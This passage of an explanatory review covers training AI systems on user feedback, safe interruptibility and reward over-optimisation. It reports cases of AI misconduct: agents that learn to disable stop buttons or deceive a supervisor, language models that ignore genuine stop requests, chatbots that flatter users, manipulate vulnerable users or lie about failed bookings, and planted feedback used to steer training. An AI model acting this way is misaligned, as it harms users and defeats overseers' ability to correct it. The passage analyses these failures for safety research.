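In a sample of 5,000 users, Jin and colleagues found that 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred expansive ones, so training everyone's chatbot on either preference would displease many people. The researchers' preference summaries are one way to avoid this. A preference can also apply to a single task, as when a user who likes long answers wants a short text message.

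Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, choose a different update for each part of a message. The model first splits the feedback into separate points, then sorts them by whether an answer could fully satisfy the original request without them:

| Kind of point | Example | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Required by the request | A factual correction | Changes the default answer |
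| Optional but compatible | A wish for a kitchen analogy | Trains a second component to suggest such changes where they fit |
| No usable target | An unrelated request for a poem | Nothing |

For the required points, the loss at each token is

KL(new model ‖ old model with the required points as a hint) + λ KL(new model ‖ old model)

averaged over the logged answer. The first term is Kleine Buening and colleagues' loss with a narrower hint. The second holds the model close to its old behaviour, so that a factual correction doesn't also change its tone. The second component reads each finished answer and either leaves it alone or asks for a specific revision.

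With Qwen3-8B and real chat logs, 19% of the points were required, 43% were optional and 38% had no usable target. The model sorted the points itself, so these shares include its mistakes, but they suggest that treating all feedback as a correction to the default would be wrong most of the time.

On MemoryBench, which uses simulated user feedback, the method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while training on whole follow-up messages reached 49.6. To see which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time from a larger model, Ministral3-14B. The MemoryBench column shows models trained on simulated feedback, and the other two show models trained on real logs:

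| Version | MemoryBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.8 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Full method | 53.2 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Optional wishes trained into the default | 51.1 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Optional wishes discarded | 51.4 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Second component never trained to leave answers alone | 50.9 | 57.6 | 64.1 |

Training optional wishes into the default lowered scores by about two points on each test, but discarding them lowered scores by about as much. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the second component helps than that overgeneralising does harm. That component also gives the full method an extra revision when it answers, which could explain part of its lead. The clearest damage is in the last row, where a component that always revised answers broke instructions that the original answers had followed.

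Real feedback was also harder to use than simulated feedback. An AI annotator judged the first feedback on a task fully usable in 97% of the simulated cases but only 50% of the real ones. On new requests from real users, the full method raised Ministral3-14B's win rate by only 1.1 points.

### Planted and private text

None of these methods can detect whether a complaint is sincere. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish benign from adversarial signals, and that users could repeatedly steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. A small group can have a large effect on a narrow subject. If accounts promoting one brand of warehouse cart write 500 of 50,000 follow-ups, they supply 1% of the data but perhaps all of the feedback about carts.

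Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, argue that when feedback differs greatly from a model's predictions, the model can't distinguish valuable new knowledge from noise or bias. They therefore group similar feedback and compare it with the improvements the model would have predicted. Where the two differ greatly, they train a separate critic to suggest revisions instead of directly training the model that writes the answers. This assumes that bad feedback rarely resembles the model's predictions. That may hold for random noise, but an attacker can write complaints that look ordinary.

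Limiting how many examples each user can contribute is a simple defence, and it may improve the result. With similar amounts of data, Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from 10. A limit won't stop someone with hundreds of accounts, so developers also need to look for sudden agreement among new users.

Private text is riskier in some methods than in others. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the follow-up only as a hint, and training adjusts the probability of the words in the logged answer, though that answer may repeat a name or address from earlier in the chat. Rewrites and edits can put a private detail into the preferred answer, which training directly makes more likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency and consent but don't test any safeguard, and Jin and colleagues leave privacy to future work.

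Developers should remove names, passwords and similar details before training, and record which examples came from which user. Deleting an example after training doesn't remove its effect on the model. Li and colleagues keep the original model frozen and store what it learns in small add-on modules, so a developer could at least detach the affected module and train a new one without that user's data.

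## Does the system learn to avoid being corrected?

A system can learn to avoid correction if interruptions reduce its reward. Some learning algorithms ignore interruptions, which leaves the system no incentive to avoid them. This protection disappears once a developer penalizes interruptions, and nobody has shown that it extends to the methods usually used to train large language models.

### How an interruption changes the task

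*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it has a higher reward, but it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If a fetching trip has a reward of 1 and a round of sorting has a reward of 0.6, the interruptions cut the average reward for a trip to 0.5. The robot then gets more reward by staying indoors, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out. It would get even more by disabling its stop button and fetching boxes without interruption.

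Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, not as an event in the environment. Once someone has pressed the stop button, the system gives up control in state s with probability θI(s) and follows an interruption policy, π_INT. I(s) depends on the state, and θ is an upper limit on the chance of interruption. Both are part of the system's design, so neither describes how often people press the button. The system's behaviour is then

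INT(π)(a | s) = θI(s) π_INT(a | s) + [1 − θI(s)] π(a | s)

The system is safely interruptible if its own policy π still becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task while θ rises to 1.

### Why Q-learning can ignore interruptions

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard ways of learning action values. After each step, they move the estimate Q(s, a) towards different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

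Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, next action carried out)

Suppose the best action in aisle 7 is worth 0.60, but the worker always takes over there and makes the cart reverse, which is worth 0.50. Q-learning values entering the aisle at 0.99 × 0.60, or about 0.59, because its target uses the best action whether or not the cart took it. Sarsa values it at about 0.50. If another route is worth 0.55, only the Sarsa cart learns to avoid aisle 7.

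Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible but ordinary Sarsa is not. They also give a safely interruptible variant, Safe Sarsa, which computes its update target using a next action drawn from the system's own policy instead of the one that was carried out.

The proof requires a finite set of states that can all be reached from one another, and the system must keep trying every action in every state. If the worker always stops the cart at a gap, the cart never finds out what lies beyond it, and the second condition fails. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some interruptions fail. One schedule that works sets the rate of random exploration to c/√n and θ to 1 − c′/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1 and I(s) = 1, the system ignores 10% of stop calls on its hundredth visit, a failure rate few warehouses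 would accept in an emergency stop, and 1% on its ten-thousandth.

The paper also assumes that the task reward is correct. The cart's reward doesn't account for scraped pallets, so a safely interruptible cart would keep squeezing past and the worker would have to keep stopping it. Safe interruptibility removes any reason for the cart to evade her, but it also prevents the cart from learning what she objects to.

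### A supervisor who can change the action

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to any supervisor or mechanism that can replace the chosen action. Their model adds one function to the usual description of a task:

P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the system's policy is π. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can describe a supervisor who first simulates the system elsewhere, or who inspects its neural network and blocks it if something looks wrong.

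A system could escape such a supervisor in two ways. It could move to states where the supervisor interferes less, for instance by hiding or by disabling an off switch. It could also change its policy so that the supervisor sees no reason to step in, for instance by behaving well only in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt work out which of these each training objective favours:

| Objective | Example | Favours hiding or disabling oversight? | Favours altering the policy to escape it? |
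|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total reward collected | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Value the best next action | Q-learning | No | No |
| Value the next action the policy intends | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Value the next action carried out | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and keep those that collect the most reward, even if they do so through deception. Empirical Sarsa takes future interference into account but chooses its current action as if nobody would change it. Virtual Sarsa uses the same idea as Safe Sarsa.

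A developer can unknowingly bring back the incentives in the first row. If she trains ten carts by Q-learning and keeps the one that collects the most reward under supervision, her selection directly maximises reward, even though none of the training runs did.

### What the algorithms did in tests

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and 10% of the time gets the other one. In either task it can do the job properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The proper job earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more. Before the real task, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy and, if it exploits the flaw there, aborts the real task at a cost of 3. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The rules of the environment give the average rewards in the last column:

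| Algorithm | Task chosen | Conduct in simulation | Conduct in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Does the job | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest conduct, for comparison | Real | Does the job | Does the job | 1.8 |

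The evolution strategy received the most reward by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their very poor scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

They also used two environments from Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one, an agent has to pass through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for good, unless it first presses a button that disables the interruption. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the button alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but pressed the button. An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's changes to its actions also ignores changes caused by damage to itself. (The Virtual Sarsa result is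 less certain for the button, since individual runs switched between strategies during training.)

These results show that the next action used in an algorithm's update predicts whether it will learn to avoid correction better than the on-policy or off-policy label does. Leike and colleagues had found that A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an off-policy relative of Q-learning, did not. They attributed this to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning, although they knew that some on-policy algorithms could be modified to behave differently. Their explanation doesn't fit Virtual Sarsa, which is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning.

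Off-policy learning isn't sufficient either. Leike and colleagues had to restrict Rainbow to one-step targets because it quickly learned to avoid the whisky with three-step targets. A longer target adds up the rewards the system actually received over several steps, so it includes the effects of any change to the system's actions. Interruptions would presumably affect the values in the same way.

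### Intended or executed actions

Rainbow's indifference to the button also depended on which action its log recorded. When the interruption replaced "left" with "up", Leike and colleagues had to train Rainbow on "up" rather than "left". Otherwise the data would have shown that moving left often fails in that corridor, and the interruption would have looked like part of the environment.

The choice can change the cart's behaviour even without a penalty. Suppose the worker stops it nine times in ten at the first gap in aisle 7, spends 10 steps backing it out and sends it on the 60-step detour. A delivery 70 steps away is worth 0.495. If the log records the executed action, squeezing past keeps its value of 0.602, based on the times she let the cart through. If the log records the intended action, the value becomes

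0.1 × 0.602 + 0.9 × 0.495 = 0.506

This is below the detour's 0.547, so the cart takes the detour straight away, as the worker wanted. But at an identical gap where she sees less and so stops the cart only one time in ten, squeezing past is worth 0.591, and the cart squeezes past. It has learned to avoid the delays she causes.

Developers should therefore log both the intended and the executed action, and choose which to train on based on what caused the change. Training on the executed action keeps a worker's takeover from affecting the learned values. The intended action is better when a wheel slips, because the cart should learn that its commands sometimes fail. Langlois and Everitt note that training on the intended action requires the change to depend only on the state and the policy's choices in that state, so it doesn't work with a supervisor who simulates the whole policy.

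Executed actions can still mislead if the worker interrupts the cart because of something its sensors can't detect, such as a wet floor. The cart's uninterrupted passes then make the gap look safer than it is.

A system can also come to rely on interruptions. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes storing the safe action that is executed when an automatic filter overrides an agent, but warns that the agent may perform poorly once the filter is removed. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents, most with some form of automatic override, and tested them with the override on and off. They concluded that training with an override always risks making the agent dependent on it. A developer can test the cart for this in a simulator where nobody takes over.

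### A penalty removes the protection

Q-learning ignores changes to its actions but still learns from rewards. When each takeover lowers the reward, as in RLIF and the other methods that penalize interventions, Q-learning will learn whatever behavior leads to fewer takeovers.

Suppose the cart can reach a shelf by a front aisle that passes the worker's desk, in 40 steps, or by a back aisle that she can hardly see, in 50. Each route has one awkward pallet, where the cart makes a dangerous move on half its trips. The worker stops 90% of these in the front aisle and 10% in the back, so she takes over on 45% of front trips and 5% of back trips. To keep the sums simple, takeovers cost no time, every trip ends in a delivery and the penalty isn't discounted:

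| Penalty per takeover | Value of front aisle | Value of back aisle | Route chosen | Takeovers per 100 trips | Dangerous moves missed per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.669 | 0.605 | Front | 45 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.624 | 0.600 | Front | 45 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.579 | 0.595 | Back | 5 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.580 | Back | 5 | 45 |

The switch happens at a penalty of about 0.16. Takeovers then fall by 89% even though the cart drives just as dangerously, and the worker misses nine times as many dangerous moves.

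The penalty could also have worked as intended. Suppose the cart can drive carefully down the front aisle in 48 steps and never need a takeover. That is worth 0.617, so at a penalty of 0.2 the cart would choose it over the back aisle. If careful driving takes 55 steps, it is worth only 0.575, and the cart would choose the back aisle. The result depends on whether careful driving or the unwatched route is worth more, and the number of takeovers doesn't show which one the cart chose.

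Leike and colleagues tested a similar case. Their agent lost 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor was present, and nothing otherwise. The supervisor was present in half of the episodes, and the agent could tell which. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Rainbow's indifference to interruptions didn't prevent this, because the supervisor changed the agent's reward instead of interrupting it.

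Adjusting the penalty to account for the worker's uneven attention, as with RLIF, would send the cart back to the front aisle, but this adjustment requires reliable audits of the back aisle. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections, so that the agent always has a reason to behave as if someone were watching. Penalizing a language model whenever a monitor flags its written reasoning creates the same kind of incentive to hide.

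### Learning from preferences instead

An agent that learns directly which actions a person prefers might avoid the problem, because it receives no task reward that an interruption could cut off. *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) tested this in Leike and colleagues' button environment. The agent sometimes pauses in unfamiliar places to ask a "parent" which of two actions to take, and it also shows the parent pairs of recorded clips. Training makes the preferred action more likely than the other. In all 100 repetitions of the experiment, the agent's most likely actions after 50 queries did not include pressing the button.

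This was a very small test. All 100 repetitions used one grid with four possible moves, and the parent was a program that gave perfect answers. The clips were only one action long, so the agent couldn't discover that pressing the button leads to more reward later. Frye and Feige have a method for moving to longer clips, which let an agent outperform its parent, but they tested it in a different environment.

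Frye and Feige also trained an agent with the supervisor present and then tested it without one. It never took the forbidden shortcut in 100 repetitions, though it got stuck against a wall in four of them. Leike and colleagues' agents had practised in unsupervised episodes and learned that the shortcut carried no penalty there. Frye and Feige's agent couldn't learn this because it got no training signal from unsupervised behaviour. A real system that keeps learning from task reward when nobody is watching wouldn't have this advantage.

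### Does any of this apply to large language models?

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover systems that store a separate value for every action in every state. Developers usually train large language models with policy-gradient methods instead, which raise or lower the probability of an action according to the reward that followed:

change in policy ∝ G × ∇ log π(a | s)

G is the reward collected after the action, often compared with an average. If a stop reduces G, every earlier choice in that run gets less credit, including choices that merely made the stop more likely.

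Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 if the user stops it. Users stop it 20% of the time when it explains its plan first and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it otherwise always finishes, its average reward is 0.80 with an explanation and 0.95 without one. Training would therefore discourage explanations, even though the reward includes no explicit penalty for being stopped.

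Leaving the stopped runs out of training would remove that difference, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that doing so is likely to introduce a bias. If a risky command would break something 30% of the time and users stop exactly those runs, the command will look perfectly safe in the remaining runs.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which include policy gradients, can easily be made safely interruptible. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button. Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, on a problem where the environment tends to carry out the actions the policy makes least likely. The evolution strategy exploited this and averaged 0.55, while Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa ignored it and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE behaved differently from all of them and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise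 account of REINFORCE's behavior to future work, so there is no equivalent guarantee for a language model.

Tests of finished models show how they respond to a stop request but not why. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded tasks and ran 63,000 tests on seven current language models. The models could check each request's signature. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on a benchmark of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' work. Failure rates were usually higher in a smaller set of tests without signatures. On the command-line tasks, Fable 5's failure rate rose from 0% to 23.0%.

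Some of that reluctance is reasonable, because stop requests can be fake. When Biyani and colleagues planted fake stop requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Fable 5 obeyed one. But some models carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine. In 12% to 26% of the failures, depending on the setting, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. Training on task completion could teach models this priority, but the experiment didn't vary the training, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.

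*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve models in an earlier shutdown experiment could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. A direct test of whether a model learns to avoid correction would train copies of it on the same tasks, with users interrupting only some of the copies, and then compare how often the two groups hide their plans or ignore a genuine stop command.

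## What happened when language models were trained on user feedback?

Language models trained on user feedback usually got better feedback afterwards. In several published cases they also learned to flatter users or avoid bad ratings, and the developers' standard tests missed some of this behavior.

### Why a rising score can hide falling quality

These failures are forms of over-optimisation, in which a proxy score is pushed so far that the thing it stands for gets worse. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's book on chatbot training, distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model does get better at earning the score, but the score is an imperfect measure of the intended goal.

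Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

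They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, the researchers measured how far the policy had moved from its start by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. The gold score, relative to the start, followed these curves:

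Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early improvement and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull quality down later. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve is easy to work out. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for illustration, it looks like this:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True quality (R) |
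|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score keeps rising down the table. A developer who watched only the proxy would choose from 60,000 answers and get barely better quality than by choosing from 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to 60,000.

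Random noise in the proxy can't explain the drop in quality. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. Then half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality, so quality rises more slowly than the proxy score but never drops. Gao and colleagues think the drop comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

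Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model should also help. Under simplifying assumptions, k rounds of this add βd log k to the final quality, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

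The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out errors in the feedback. Real people can give a high rating to something that isn't good for them.

### Later revisions of the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train the policy directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimization.

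How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data its reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. The formula fitted their experiments closely, though a reward model again stood in for people. Data has a weak effect in it, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 25%. A company with millions of user ratings may therefore have less room to optimise than the number suggests.

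Quality can fall without rising first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between training steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence from the starting model was still below 0.01, so staying close to that model doesn't guarantee that quality will hold.

Optimising for an imperfect proxy does not always lower quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the one with the highest score does no harm. Lambert's claim that over-optimisation is unavoidable in chatbot training is therefore too strong for imperfect proxies in general, but it is a sensible working assumption because a learned reward model is unlikely to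 be wrong by the same amount for every answer.

### A warning from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked at what happens when the raters themselves are easy to please. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained chatbot, on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. Their training method, KTO, learns from single answers marked good or bad, which is the form that thumbs ratings take. They tried four settings:

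| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

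The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users easy to influence in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while treating everyone else properly. This also happened when the descriptions didn't directly call those users gullible.

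Ordinary checks can easily miss such selective behaviour. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The chatbot trained with that share of vulnerable users scored the same as before training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the benchmark scores. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking.

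These results are good evidence that training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't show how often it would happen with real people. The researchers call the risky-advice setting unrealistic and ran no experiments with real users. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead paid human evaluators about factual and coding answers.

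Companies have since published results from training on real users' feedback, and some of these support the broader warning about flattery. But neither OpenAI's accounts of the episode below nor Meta's main engagement tests compare how a model treated more and less easily influenced users, so the evidence for the claim about targeting still comes from simulations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

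On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Lambert cites a user who said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", which the model called incredibly powerful.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short first account, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explained that the update had combined several changes, including changes to memory, fresher data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

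A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and has a 60% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and has an 85% chance. If the ratings have 20% of the weight and the primary reward has the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.73. Above a ratings weight of about 29%, the flattering answer scores higher. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

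The evidence that the thumbs ratings were at fault is suggestive but incomplete. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Neither account compares versions trained with and without the new reward.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good |
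| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the behaviour felt slightly off |
| Dedicated test for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process |

OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests rely partly on thumbs ratings, so a model trained to collect thumbs-ups could do well on them without being better.

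By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of each update. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may be difficult, since *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* cautions that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay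 with a product, can be much harder to model.

### Training for hearts

That paper describes how Meta tested the same kind of trade-off with published weights. Meta's researchers trained a model to predict whether a chatbot's message would get a heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three chatbots that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had, next to fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In an A/B test, each one answered at least a million prompts from real users:

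| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Effect on the other scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Small drop in helpfulness, drop in safety |
| 0.3 | +28% | Larger drop in helpfulness, similar drop in safety |

In the paper's introduction, the researchers claim that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but both scores fell in their results. One reason is that users rarely give hearts to refusals, so the hearts model sometimes penalized correct ones. When the researchers optimized too hard, the chatbot began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often give hearts as they end a conversation, which is probably why these lines scored well.

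The hearts model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier chatbots not trained for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in A/B tests, and the two chatbots trained on it received more hearts. But users mainly gave hearts to responses with a positive tone, a problem that better prediction wouldn't have fixed.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's character chatbot

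*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of training on user data over time. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta released the other eight by April 2025.

For each version, the team collected recent conversations and paid annotators to judge which of two replies was more engaging. They trained reward models on these judgments, used those models to train the chatbot, and ran a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. The two main measures were engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the share of test periods in which a user engages, averaged across users, so a user active in three of seven periods counts as 0.43. Depth is the average amount of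 engagement among users who engage at all.

Both measures are needed because depth can rise when people stop using the product. If three users chat for 10, 10 and 100 minutes, the average is 40 minutes. If one of the 10-minute users leaves, the average rises to 55 minutes.

Seven of the eight released versions improved both measures. The exception was version 12:

| Version | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
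| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Before release, the team also calculated a win rate, which is how often the reward model scores the new version's reply higher than the old version's. Successful versions usually had win rates of 50% to 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which comes from contractors and staff who test the chatbot. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot toward replies that the reward model scored unreliably. The share of replies with emojis also jumped in versions 11 and 12.

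The team then adopted a rule that the win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Versions 13 to 15 followed the rule and engagement rose again, but the team changed its annotation guidelines and training data at the same time. Breaking the rule is a reasonable warning sign, but the exact threshold is based on one failure, and a chatbot that really was much better than the last one would also break it. The gap between the two win rates was probably the clearer warning.

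The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 was 72.5% accurate on that batch but only 56% to 58% accurate on the next three (guessing would give 50%). Each time the team added a new batch to the training data, accuracy on that batch rose to between 72% and 74%. This supports Gao and colleagues' case for fresh feedback.

### Why Meta stopped short of using user signals as the reward

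Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict what users would do next, such as give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. They found four biases that make these models easy to exploit:

| Bias | Pattern in the data | What the model rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users skip rating a clarifying question and rate the final answer | Long answers instead of clarifying questions |
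| Ending bias | Users give a thumbs-up as they leave | Thanks, farewells and flattery |
| Uneven ratios | The balance of good and bad ratings differs between, say, romantic role-play and image requests | The kind of conversation, not the quality of the reply |
| Confounding context | Earlier messages show whether the user is already satisfied | The mood of earlier turns, not the latest reply |

They cite these biases and the failure of version 12 as reasons not to use the models as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Instead, the system writes several replies to the same message, the models' scores help to choose one, and the chatbot learns to copy it. Only the predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue within ten minutes were reliable enough for this.

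Ranking puts less pressure on a flawed score because it can only select replies a model has already produced. But best-of-n sampling also follows Gao and colleagues' curve, and the pressure builds if a developer repeats the sampling and selection. Meta's hearts experiment used repeated rounds of best-of-four selection, and the chatbot still learned to say "Bye! Sending Love!".

Correcting the reward model may not be enough either. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before passing them to the reward model. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot learned to use them from earlier turns in the conversations.

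### Engagement is not the same as benefit

The *CharacterFlywheel* team openly states that its goal is engagement, and everything in its tests depends on it. Some other qualities improved. For example, the chatbot broke its character instructions in 26.6% of tested replies in version 2 and 5.8% in version 8. Others got worse. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a set of hard maths problems, while the comparable Llama model scored 68.0%.

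None of this shows whether people were better off. A lonely user who stays up all night with an AI character raises engagement depth in the same way as one who enjoys a long story. Version 12 counted as a failure because people used it less, but it would have counted as a success in the same A/B test if its flattery or emojis had kept people chatting for longer. To measure benefit, Meta would need other evidence, such as what users think a month later of the time they spent.

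### Accepted and rejected code

Programmers often find out quickly whether a suggestion was useful, so their choices may be better evidence than a heart or thumbs-up. Cursor's Tab feature, which handles over 400 million requests a day, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press a key to accept. The company trained the model itself to make no suggestion when it doesn't have a good one, rather than adding a separate filter.

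Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further ones. Cursor releases a new version and collects the data for the next training step within two hours, so the model learns from reactions to its current behaviour.

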